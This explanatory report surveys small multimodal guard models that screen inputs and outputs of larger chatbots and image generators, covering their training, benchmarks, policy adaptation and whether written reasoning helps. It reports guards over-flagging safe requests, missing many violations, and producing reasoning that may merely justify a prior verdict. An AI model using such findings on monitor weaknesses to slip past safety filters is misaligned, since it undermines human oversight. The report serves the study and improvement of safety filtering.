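# Small multimodal guard models as safety filters for larger AI systems

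## What is a guard model, and where does it sit in a larger system?

A guard model is an AI model built solely to check what goes into or comes out of another AI system and decide whether it may pass. The guarded system is usually a chatbot or an image generator, and is usually much larger than the guard. The guard compares each item with a policy, the written rules that define unsafe content, and returns a verdict. Other names for guard models include guardrail, safeguard, moderator and safety classifier.

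Early guards processed only text, so they could not check the photographs, screenshots and scanned forms that chatbots later began to accept. Multimodal guards process images too, and most are vision-language models. An ordinary language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). A vision-language model also has a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors that the language model can process alongside the text. One run of the whole sequence through the network is called a forward pass. A chatbot needs a forward pass for every token it writes, so a long answer takes hundreds, but a guard can in principle classify its input in one.

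### One request, from upload to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a market stall with a lamp, a radio and a handgun on it, and types "how do I buy this". The text and the picture are each harmless alone. Any harm would be a joint harm, one that arises only from the image and text together. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) uses the same question, about a picture with several objects, to show why requests are hard to classify.

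The application sends the request to the guard before the guarded system receives it. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4, the company's 2025 guard, receives a list of unsafe categories, the conversation with its images, and an instruction to assess only the last message. It replies "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the message violates. For an input check, the conversation must not yet contain the answer, so the guard has to judge the market stall example without knowing which object the user means. Chi and colleagues concede that some such cases are hard to decide.

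If the request passes, the guarded system generates its answer. The application then calls the guard again with both the request and the answer, because the request supplies context. Most of the ambiguity is gone by this point, since the answer shows whether the system gave harmless information about lamp prices or unsafe information about buying a handgun without a background check. Chi and colleagues recommend the output check for ambiguous requests, and their results support this. On Meta's internal test set, their guard caught 62% of unsafe requests and 92% of unsafe answers. They still advise operators to run both checks. An input check also stops a bad request before the larger model spends any computation on it.

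Chatbots show their answers as they write them. Alibaba AAIG's *PGuard* (2026) points out that checking only the finished answer is then too late, because the user has already read the text. With streaming screening, the application instead checks the answer repeatedly during generation and can stop it partway.

The surrounding application acts on the guard's verdict by passing the item, blocking it, or escalating it to a slower model or a person. *PGuard* adds milder options, such as reporting a flagged passage without stopping it, or steering the rest of the answer. It also describes a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute scores all traffic and only flagged content goes on to a guard that needs more. To someone outside the system, a block can look like any other software error. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for six images and received none,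 only a message with the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual").

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a commercial system with the same basic structure but more layers. A language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A separate "safety reasoning model", whose size OpenAI does not give, then checks all text and images before they enter the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also reviews for biological misuse after the fact, using human reviewers, and suspends some accounts when it finds a pattern.

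OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. With the Sunburst version of the generator, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to a block, and 1.09% to a forbidden image that no layer caught. These rates varied widely by category. For hate, 87.7% of prompts led to a safe image and 11.9% to a block, while for sexual content the figures were 10.4% and 89.1%.

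### Why not just train the larger model to refuse?

Developers also train the main model itself to refuse some requests, which changes its weights. Chi and colleagues call this model-level mitigation and contrast it with system-level mitigation, where an external component such as a guard does the filtering and the main model stays unchanged. The usual argument for the external component is the "alignment tax" of safety training, which Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *GuardReasoner-VL* as a loss of some creativity, helpfulness and reasoning. They take this claim from earlier work and do not measure the loss themselves. A guard also makes the system less helpful when it blocks harmless requests.

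An operator can also use a guard alongside the main model's own safeguards. Chi and colleagues present their guard as an additional layer of protection, since an attacker has to get past both.

A separate guard mainly makes filtering easier for an operator to control. Meta presents Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for two versions of Llama Guard 3, so an operator can change the filter without changing the chatbot. A guard is also easier to audit, because each verdict is a separate record with a label and often a category, while a chatbot's refusal is part of the conversation text. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, built a guard that can also write a short explanation citing the rules that an item breaks. They intend this mode for audit and policy review, and leave it off where speed matters.

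An operator may also want to change the policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticized the moderation tools of the time because each enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished a user's message from an AI's reply. Meta's first Llama Guard model took the list of categories as part of its input, so an operator could edit the list without retraining the model. *Shieldstral* (2026) goes further and lets operators phrase the policy as a yes/no question at run time, arguing that content which suits a cybersecurity research tool may do deep harm on a mental-health platform.

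OpenAI's own guard models reason from whatever written policy the operator supplies, so an operator with an unusual policy can have a working filter quickly. That filter may not be the best one available, because classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

A separate guard also has drawbacks. The operator must run a second model, and that model has no access to the internal workings of the one it screens. The alternative is a built-in detector, a small classifier that reads the guarded system's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. *PGuard*, a detector of this kind, avoids most of the duplicated computation, but it depends on the internals of one particular model, so the operator can't swap parts as freely.

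### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard can fail in two directions, by letting unsafe items through or by flagging safe ones. Take an invented example of 1,000 requests, of which 100 are truly unsafe:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Here 36% of the flags are mistakes even though the guard wrongly flags only 5% of safe requests, because safe requests far outnumber unsafe ones.

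Guard benchmarks usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so strong recall cannot fully make up for poor precision. But the formula leaves out the 855 safe requests that the guard correctly let through, so two guards with similar F1 can differ widely in how often they wrongly flag safe requests. Chi and colleagues' guard had an F1 of 0.733 on unsafe requests, modestly above the 0.661 of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that they prompted to do the same job. Yet the guard wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe requests, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged 48.5%. GPT-4o also caught more of the unsafe requests (84% against 62%), as one would expect of a model that flags so many. Some of GPT-4o's extra flags came from the scoring, because Chi and colleagues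 counted a request as flagged "unsafe" whenever GPT-4o declined to classify it.

Many guards return a score instead of a label, and the operator sets the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Published figures therefore describe a guard at one threshold, and an operator may well choose another. The choice matters especially at high volume. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If nearly all of those are harmless, a guard with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block about 40 million images a week.

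### How small is "small"?

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Small multimodal guards have roughly 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, while the systems they might screen have a hundred billion or more. Alibaba tested its detector on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model with 397 billion parameters to write training examples for guards with 3 and 7 billion. A guard with 4 billion parameters is about 3% the size of the first large model and 1% the size of the second.

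Those percentages reflect memory use better than computation. Many large models are mixtures of experts, so only part of the network runs for any given token. The "A10B" in the Qwen name stands for 10 billion active parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and uses them all, so it does slightly more arithmetic per token than the Qwen model, which is ten times its size. It saves computation by writing a few tokens where a chatbot writes hundreds, and it needs less hardware because it fits on a single graphics processor.

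A guard model also doesn't have to be small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, and a smaller version has 21 billion. Both classify only text. Developers choose small guards to save money and reduce delay. Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models available to them, mainly because it would be cheaper to run.

### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

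| Date | Guard | Parameters | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | 7 billion | text |
| September 2024 | omni-moderation | not published | text, images |
| September 2024 | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | text, images |
| 2025 | LlavaGuard | 7 billion | images |
| April 2025 | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | text, images |
| May 2025 | GuardReasoner-VL | 3 and 7 billion | text, images |
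| July 2026 | Shieldstral | 3 billion | text, images |
| August 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | text, images |
| 2026 | GuardReasoner-Omni | 3 and 7 billion | text, images, video, audio |

Meta built the first Llama Guard from a small dataset of 13,997 requests and replies labelled by its in-house testers, with a quarter set aside for evaluation. Llama Guard 4 uses the same format. It takes the policy as part of the input, treats checking users' messages and checking AI replies as separate tasks, and answers with a single word and a list of categories.

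Guard models began to handle images in 2024. That September, OpenAI offered a free hosted service, and Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that operators could run themselves. The hosted service returns a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on 22,500 requests and about 40,000 requests paired with replies, each with one image.

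Developers then tried different ways of making a better guard. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, by removing its routed experts, the parts of the network that switch on only for some tokens. Helff and colleagues focused on images with LlavaGuard. Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-VL as a reasoning guard, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas a single-pass guard's score comes from one forward pass.

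On a test of images without text, the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL reached an F1 of 70.9%, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, nearly four times its size, scored 0.5%. The test favored GuardReasoner-VL because Liu and colleagues drew the test images from the same collections as their training images, and because Chi and colleagues had designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about images, not images alone.

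By 2026 the typical new guard was smaller than its predecessors but did more. The 4-billion-parameter Nemotron guard of Singh and colleagues takes a request, an image and a reply together, works in 12 languages, and can apply an operator's custom policy. Zhu and colleagues extended their guards to video and sound. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, includes four of the year's guards among its baselines (Nemotron, Shieldstral, GuardReasoner-Omni and SingGuard), all in versions with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Llama Guard 4, the largest Llama Guard model, now appears in new papers mainly as a baseline.

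## How does a small guard turn an image and a text into a verdict?

Shieldstral, the 3-billion-parameter guard that Mistral released in August 2026, is a convenient example because its design is simple and its developers published most of how they built it. It treats every check as one yes/no question about one piece of content and computes the answer in a single forward pass.

### The instruction, the question and the content

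The application sends Shieldstral two messages. The first is fixed, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* prints it in full. It instructs the model to judge a document against a query and an instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The second message has three labelled fields. The instruction field sets the context and the strictness, and can also define what counts as unsafe. The query field holds the question, for example "Does this content promote physical violence?" The document field holds the content to be judged, which can be a user's request, a chatbot's answer, both together, or an image with or without text.

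The operator sets the whole policy in the first two fields, the instruction and the query. In the market stall example, the operator might ask for a strict standard in the instruction and write the query "Does this request seek help with buying a weapon?" The document would be the photograph followed by the words "how do I buy this".

The question needs careful wording because the score measures only how strongly the guard leans towards "yes". A "yes" to the weapon question means a violation, but a "yes" to "Did the assistant refuse the request?", which Shieldstral can also answer, may be what the operator wants. A policy with ten separate rules needs either ten questions or one broad question whose answer doesn't show which rule the item broke.

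### From pixels to a score

The vision encoder runs first. Shieldstral's encoder follows the design of *Pixtral 12B* (2024), an earlier Mistral model whose encoder has 400 million parameters. Shieldstral's encoder divides the picture into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector for each. It accepts pictures of different sizes and shapes without squashing them into a square, and a marker after each row of patches lets the language model distinguish a wide picture from a tall one. The patch vectors then go into the document field next to the vectors for the words. The whole sequence is limited to about 32,000 tokens, according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), which puts the model's full size at 3.8 billion parameters.

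The language model now processes the whole sequence once. In each of its layers, every position can draw on the positions before it. By the last position, where an answer would begin, the model can therefore combine the question about weapons, the patches that show the handgun and the word "this". At that position it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A chatbot would pick its next token from this list. Shieldstral keeps only two of the logits, the one for "yes" and the one for "no". The softmax function turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

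score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 2.1 and the logit for "no" is 0.7 (both invented). Then e^2.1 ≈ 8.17 and e^0.7 ≈ 2.01, so the score is 8.17 / (8.17 + 2.01) ≈ 0.80. The guard flags the request because the score is above the default threshold of 0.5, which is the same as "yes" having the higher logit. At a threshold of 0.9, the "yes" logit would have to be higher by about 2.2. Here it is higher by only 1.4, so the request would pass.

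The result depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of −4.9 and −6.3 would also give 0.80, even if the model assigned some third word a far higher probability. The result would not reveal this, but such cases should be rare because every training example ends in "yes" or "no".

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the score as calibrated. Strictly, that would mean that about 80% of items scored 0.8 break the rule. The technical report, *Shieldstral*, gives its results at the 0.5 threshold, which doesn't establish that the score is calibrated. An operator who prefers another threshold has good reason to test it first on labelled items from their own traffic.

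### Guards with a fixed list of categories

Llama Guard 4 writes out category codes with its verdict, so one call covers its whole list of categories, whereas Shieldstral would need a question for each. The drawback is that Llama Guard 4 learned that particular list in training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 fixed categories for Llama Guard, nine for LlavaGuard and six for Google's ShieldGemma. An operator can exempt a category from Llama Guard's list or adjust the rules within LlavaGuard's, but according to the paper, neither guard can cover a new kind of harm without retraining.

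Inan and colleagues were more optimistic, claiming that operators could edit the first Llama Guard's list of categories. Both views can be right, because the prompt accepts a new category as text but the model may not act on it. The results in *Shieldstral* suggest that Llama Guard 4 often doesn't. On a test with 52 narrow categories of harm, it reached an F1 of 97.8% for the promotion of suicide, the best of ten guards, and 0% for kidnapping. Shieldstral's developers designed that test, and Meta did not build Llama Guard 4 for it. Still, one would expect such a wide spread from a model that has learned a fixed list of categories.

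Whether a guard gives a label or a score does not depend on where its policy comes from. The Nemotron guard of Singh and colleagues, for example, writes a label and accepts custom policies. A program can also get a score from a guard that writes labels by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as its first word. *SingGuard* (2026), a report from Ant Group, describes a family of guards with 2 to 8 billion parameters that use this comparison to determine when a quick answer is good enough.

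### What each training step is meant to fix

Shieldstral starts from Ministral-3B, a general model with no safety training. In the developers' validation test, Ministral-3B never reported a violation. The guard learned to detect violations from about 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated texts and 4.5 million samples with images.

Some public datasets mark text only as safe or unsafe, while others use dozens of categories. They also draw the line in different places, so a model trained on all of them could get conflicting labels for the same insult. The developers therefore wrote a conversion program for each dataset that recasts its labels as answers to yes/no questions. The tag "violence", for example, becomes a "yes" to "Does this content promote violence?" To account for the datasets' different standards, the instruction field in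 the model's input specifies how strict to be. The standard is strict for collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules) and lenient for datasets about the quality of answers.

The developers also varied the wording of the instructions and questions, and how they marked who was speaking, so that the guard would not depend on one phrasing. Then they had another language model check the labels and removed the samples where it disagreed. This removes annotation errors, but probably also some hard cases that the checking model got wrong.

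A guard could do well on such data by ignoring the question and detecting only whether a text is harmful in some way. To prevent this, the developers paired each harmful text with questions about harms it does not contain, for which the right answer is "no". For instance, hostile content about one group of people also appears with a question about a different group.

Public categories are too broad to teach finer distinctions, so the developers had a language model write new examples. They gave it a harmless text and two closely related categories, a target and a neighbour, from a tree of 73 narrow categories. The model rewrote the text to break the target policy but not the neighbouring one, and wrote a question about each. In one published example, the rewritten message proposes setting a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The right answer is "yes" to the question about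 physical violence and "no" to the question about the neighbouring category. Because the text is identical in both samples, the guard must use the question to get both answers right. Mistral argues that this skill carries over to policies the guard has never seen, so developers would not have to cover every policy in advance, which is impossible.

Training on the generated texts made the guard catch far more violations but also wrongly flag more texts. On validation texts from a separate set of categories, a version trained only on public data caught 46.0% of violations (its recall), and 90.8% of the texts it flagged were violations (its precision). With the generated texts added, recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 75.9%.

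Unsafe images were scarce because public collections are small and a language model can't make a photograph harmful the way it can rewrite a sentence. The developers added ordinary pictures from image-classification and object-detection datasets as safe examples. They then varied the questions asked about the pictures, using about 2,000 phrasings to cover 14 kinds of visual harm. Roughly 30% of these questions are inverted ("Is this image safe from violence?") to keep the guard from learning that "yes" always means harmful. A second vision-language model scored every pairing of image and question, and the developers discarded the doubtful pairs, using a looser standard for violations because there were few of them.

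One labelling rule from this stage affects the market stall example. Where a dataset contains images with text, the developers ask about the image alone, the text alone and the two combined, and they label the combination unsafe if either part is unsafe. A harmless picture with a harmless sentence therefore always counts as safe. The guard cannot learn from these samples to recognize harm that arises only from the combination, and it may even learn to treat such combinations as safe. By contrast, Ant Group's team made training examples for SingGuard by splitting a harmful intent between a picture and a sentence that each look innocent.

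### Merging the checkpoints

The last step is meant to correct the overflagging by blending three sets of weights. The developers had trained two checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights), one on public data alone and one on public and generated data together. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, after finding that full fine-tuning gave about the same results. They then blended the two checkpoints with the general instruction-following version of Ministral-3B, in the proportions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For this they used SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to another along an arc and so avoids the shrinking that a plain average of two differing sets tends to cause.

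| Checkpoint | F1 on Aegis v2, a public benchmark | F1 on unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Blend of both with the general model | 88.0% | 88.7% |

The blend recovers most of the performance lost to the generated texts on the public benchmark. It also outperforms both of its main components on the unfamiliar categories, where precision returns to 92.0% and recall is 85.7%. The general model contributes little to this, since adding it alone to the second checkpoint raised F1 there by only 0.2 points.

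### New categories, familiar harms

For the final test of unfamiliar policies, the developers wrote a second tree of categories, with different names and boundaries, and had different language models write the test texts. The texts come in pairs, each made up of two harmful rewrites of the same harmless sentence, such as one about a beating and one about a kidnapping. The guard answers the same question about both texts, and the correct answer is "yes" for only one of them. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 94.1%.

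This is a strong result for a small model, though the test somewhat favors it. Ten of the test's 12 broad groups of harm have counterparts in the training data, so most of the "new" categories are familiar harms with different definitions. The test also contains no images, and its policies have none of the features that make real ones awkward, such as exemptions or bans on things most people consider harmless. A medical site permits nudity that a children's app forbids, so a guard that follows each policy has to give opposite verdicts on the same photograph. Three other groups tested guards on policy changes like this in 2026, but none tested Shieldstral.

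### The same picture under a different policy

Piao and colleagues built their test, SafeEditBench, from 62 pairs of pictures. In each pair, an image editor had changed only the harmful detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the pictures under five policies, ranging from the loosest, L1, which allows every picture, to the strictest, L5, which forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the pictures unsafe. The overall score is the average F1 across the policies, except that accuracy replaces F1 for L1 because no pictures are unsafe under that policy.

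Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no guard training, scored 48.7. The specialized guards scored lower, with LlavaGuard-7B at 44.2, the related QwenGuard-7B at 32.8, and Llama Guard at 22.7. Llama Guard scored 100 on policy L1 but zero on three of the other policies, so its perfect score comes more from a tendency to pass images than from applying the policy. QwenGuard had apparently lost some of its general ability to follow instructions, since it replied with a safety assessment when asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene.

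Piao and colleagues attribute this to supervised fine-tuning on a single policy, in which a model learns to reproduce the given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The model trained on L1 called everything safe, which was nearly inevitable because L1 has no unsafe examples. Training on L5 was more informative. It raised the L5 score from 70.3 to 84.4 but lowered the L1 score from 47.5 to 40.7. Training on L5 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct, changed both scores less, to 72.9 on L5 and 42.4 on L1.

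The paper's own guard, SafeGuard-VL, is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for giving the right verdict under whichever policy is in the prompt. Trained only this way, it scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench. With training on edited pairs of pictures as well, it scored 49.4, the best overall score in the comparison but less than one point above the general model that had no guard training. On L2, which permits sexually suggestive pictures but restricts some violent and hateful ones, the same guard had an F1 of only 23.1. With so few pictures, small differences between models mean little, but all of the scores are low.

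An average F1 can also hide the most important failure here, which is ignoring the policy. A guard that gives each picture the same verdict under every policy will still be right some of the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure on which such a guard scores zero. Its benchmark has 265 pictures and 2,000 test items, so each picture appears under seven or eight combinations of rules. The measure uses pairs of items that have the same picture but opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair only if the guard gets both items right. A guard that tossed a coin for each item would get about 25% of the pairs.

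Song and colleagues had three vision-language models record plain facts about each picture, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. A program then applied the rules to these facts to produce the labels. The rules cover seven areas, from nudity to private data. Song and colleagues left 12 of the 28 policies out of the training data for their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard.

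| Model | Average F1 | Pairs right, first 16 policies | Pairs right, 12 held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 19.6% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 59.2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only (7B) | 51.0% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 70.6% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (3B) | 66.7% | 79.0% | 50.5% |
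| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |

The first three guards do far worse than a coin flip because they almost always give the same picture the same verdict. This includes SafeGuard-VL, even though its developers designed it to adapt. The two large general models, which newer versions have since replaced, do much better without any special training.

PolicyShiftGuard owes its lead to a training method that resembles Shieldstral's contrasts. Where Shieldstral's developers kept the text and changed the question, Song and colleagues keep the picture and change the policy, and they add a penalty that compares the two cases directly:

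penalty = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and m is the margin the developers require. With a margin of 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 (again invented), the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty reaches zero only when the blocking policy's score is at least 1 higher than the other. When Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the same pairs without this penalty, its average F1 fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. More examples of changing policies evidently helped only when the training objective compared them.

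Even so, the guard is much better at policies like those it trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the first 16 policies to 69.9% on the held-out ones, and the 3-billion-parameter version's fell from 86.6% to 61.1%. People who took the same test scored 88% and 90%, so the held-out policies were no harder for them. The test also resembles PolicyShiftGuard's training data in other ways. Both sets of policies have the same structure and are mostly in English, and a company's own rulebook may look quite different.

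*UniGuard* (2026) found a similar limit with a guard of only 0.6 billion parameters. Adding written policies to its training data raised its score on one policy benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but the added policies came from the same domain as that benchmark. The gains on two other benchmarks were minor.

### Changing the rules for whole conversations

SingGuard can judge questions and answers as well as pictures, and Ant Group trained it from the start to handle changing rules. The team took labelled examples, edited the rules by adding exemptions or by widening or narrowing their scope, and then relabelled the examples to match. They also gave the guard different selections of rules, and changed the rules' wording and titles so that it could not rely on familiar names.

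*SingGuard* tests policy-following on 2,000 items in four equal groups, with irrelevant rules mixed in as distractors. In the paper's headline result, SingGuard's slow mode, which goes through the rules one by one in writing before answering, reaches an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model, so this is not a comparison of SingGuard before and after training.

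| What changes | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule replaces the one that a harmful item broke | unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| A new rule forbids a previously acceptable item | unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| The rule that a harmful item broke is gone | safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| An acceptable item stays acceptable | safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Average | | 64.65% | 74.15% |

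All of the improvement is in the two groups where the correct verdict is "unsafe". In the other two, SingGuard is slightly worse than the general model. It enforces rules more often, but is no better at allowing content once the rule against it is removed. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model that reasons before it answers, achieved part of the same gain without guard training, averaging 70.85%.

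The second row would matter most to operators, since the main attraction of a written policy is that they can ban something new by adding a sentence. At SingGuard's rate, the guard would miss 43 of every 100 violations of the added rule, or 46 in the fast mode, which skips the written reasoning.

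## Does a small guard need to reason before it decides?

At least for routine checks, research from 2026 casts doubt on claims by some developers that written reasoning makes a guard more accurate and gives the operator a readable explanation. Written reasoning helped SingGuard only slightly in enforcing a newly added rule. It is also slow, because a guard has to write a couple of hundred tokens before it gives a verdict.

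### Training a guard to reason

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-VL from the general model Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce written reasoning and verdicts for about 123,000 examples. Half of these were text, a tenth were images, and the rest combined the two. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, in about five short steps per example. They gave GPT-4o the correct labels and instructed it to reach them without mentioning them, so the guard learned from reasoning written to justify a known answer.

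The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 12,000 hard examples. Liu and colleagues ran the guard four times on each training example and kept those it got wrong every time. They also merged some pairs of examples and labelled the result harmful if either part was, so that the guard would learn to find harmful content surrounded by harmless content. The reward was:

reward = (s − 1) / min(length, β)²

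Here s is the share of the guard's two verdicts (on the request and on the reply) that are correct, length is the length of its reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. If both verdicts are correct, the reward is 0, the maximum, at any length. If one is wrong, s is 0.5, and with β set to 1 the reward is −2 at length 0.5 but −0.5 at length 1. The smaller penalty for mistakes after longer reasoning encourages the guard to write more about hard examples.

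A version called Eco encourages shorter reasoning by setting β to 1/6, so reasoning beyond a sixth of the maximum length earns no extra reward. At the 3-billion-parameter size, Eco generates 187 tokens on average instead of 213, and its F1 falls only from 77.65% to 77.27%.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base models on the same examples with the reasoning removed. These versions had lower F1 scores than the ones that learned to reason. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning helps a guard that handles images.

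### A guard that compares vectors

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested the opposite design with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that generates no text. ResponseGuard is built from an embedding model, which turns each input into a single vector so that inputs with similar meanings get similar vectors.

ResponseGuard processes the request, the reply and any image in a single forward pass and keeps only the vector at the last position. It compares this vector with six reference vectors learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content. Having several vectors for harmful content lets it cover different kinds of harm without a separate label for each.

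The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The guard divides each similarity by 0.2, takes the exponential, and averages the results separately for the safe vectors (S) and the harmful ones (H). The score is the harmful share of the total:

score = H / (H + S)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the similarities are 0.3 and 0.1 for the safe vectors, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the harmful ones. Then S ≈ 3.07 and H ≈ 6.36, and the score is 6.36 / 9.43 ≈ 0.67. Most of H comes from the similarity of 0.6, so a close match with one kind of harm can be enough for a flag.

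Na trained ResponseGuard on the GuardReasoner-VL examples, without the reasoning, and compared the two guards on the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues had used.

| | ResponseGuard (2B) | GuardReasoner-VL (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on replies | 77.31% | 76.56% |
| – text only | 79.71% | 78.83% |
| – with an image | 71.60% | 71.19% |
| F1 on requests | 75.91% | 78.71% |
| – text only | 77.76% | 78.74% |
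| – image only | 65.52% | 70.93% |
| – image and text | 82.41% | 86.47% |
| Median time per verdict | 67.6 milliseconds, plus 88 for an image | 10.12 seconds |

The two guards are practically tied on replies. ResponseGuard's slight lead comes mainly from the two largest text datasets, and the reasoning guard is ahead on the other three. The 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL scores slightly higher than both, at 77.58%. The reasoning guard has a clearer lead on requests, most of it on items with images. Na suspects that this gap is due more to ResponseGuard's weak image perception than to its lack of reasoning, but did not test that directly.

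The difference in time is far larger. GuardReasoner-VL generated about 238 tokens per verdict, and ResponseGuard was about 150 times faster on the same graphics processor, or about 65 times faster when there was an image to process. GuardReasoner-VL's speed works out to about 24 tokens a second, which is slow for a 3-billion-parameter model, so better-tuned software would probably narrow the gap but hardly close it. ResponseGuard is already fast enough to check a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence as it is written.

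### Does the reasoning change the verdict?

Na also tested whether GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts depend on the reasoning it writes. Language models choose words partly at random, so Na could generate five different chains of reasoning for each item. Two chains for the same item led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. The length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.03). Na concludes that the reasoning may largely justify a verdict the guard has already reached. That would fit the guard's training, because GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning to match known answers.

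Stable verdicts alone don't show that a guard can decide without reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper five times should get 408 every time, however they lay out the steps, but may still need the steps. A better test is to train the same model with and without reasoning. Na compares two guards, ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, that also differ in their base models, sizes and training objectives. ResponseGuard's newer base model could account for some of its performance. The study also has a single author and covers only one reasoning guard (with its Eco variant) and one family of benchmarks.

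Na (2026) had already run the missing test on text a month earlier, in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* Na trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 127,465 examples, either with written reasoning or with labels alone. The average F1 over three training runs of each version was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. A published reasoning guard of the same size, which went through a longer training process on the same examples, reached 82.05%. Na's text guard, LeanGuard, reached 82.90% with 395 million parameters and no reasoning.

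This result conflicts with the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which reasoning helped. One possible explanation is that reasoning matters more for images, which Na's text-only test could not show. *DeepSight* (2026) offers weak support for this. It compared the safety of chatbots, not guards, and found reasoning and non-reasoning models about equally safe on text. On tests with images, the reasoning models had a slightly higher average safety rate (0.5633 against 0.5383), but the two averages cover different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap.

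For text, Na also tested whether the guard's verdict could be detected in its activations before it finished writing its reasoning. Na fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to activations from the moment of the verdict and then applied it to earlier ones. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. This is better evidence than the resampling test that the decision comes before the reasoning, although an average can hide changes that cancel out.

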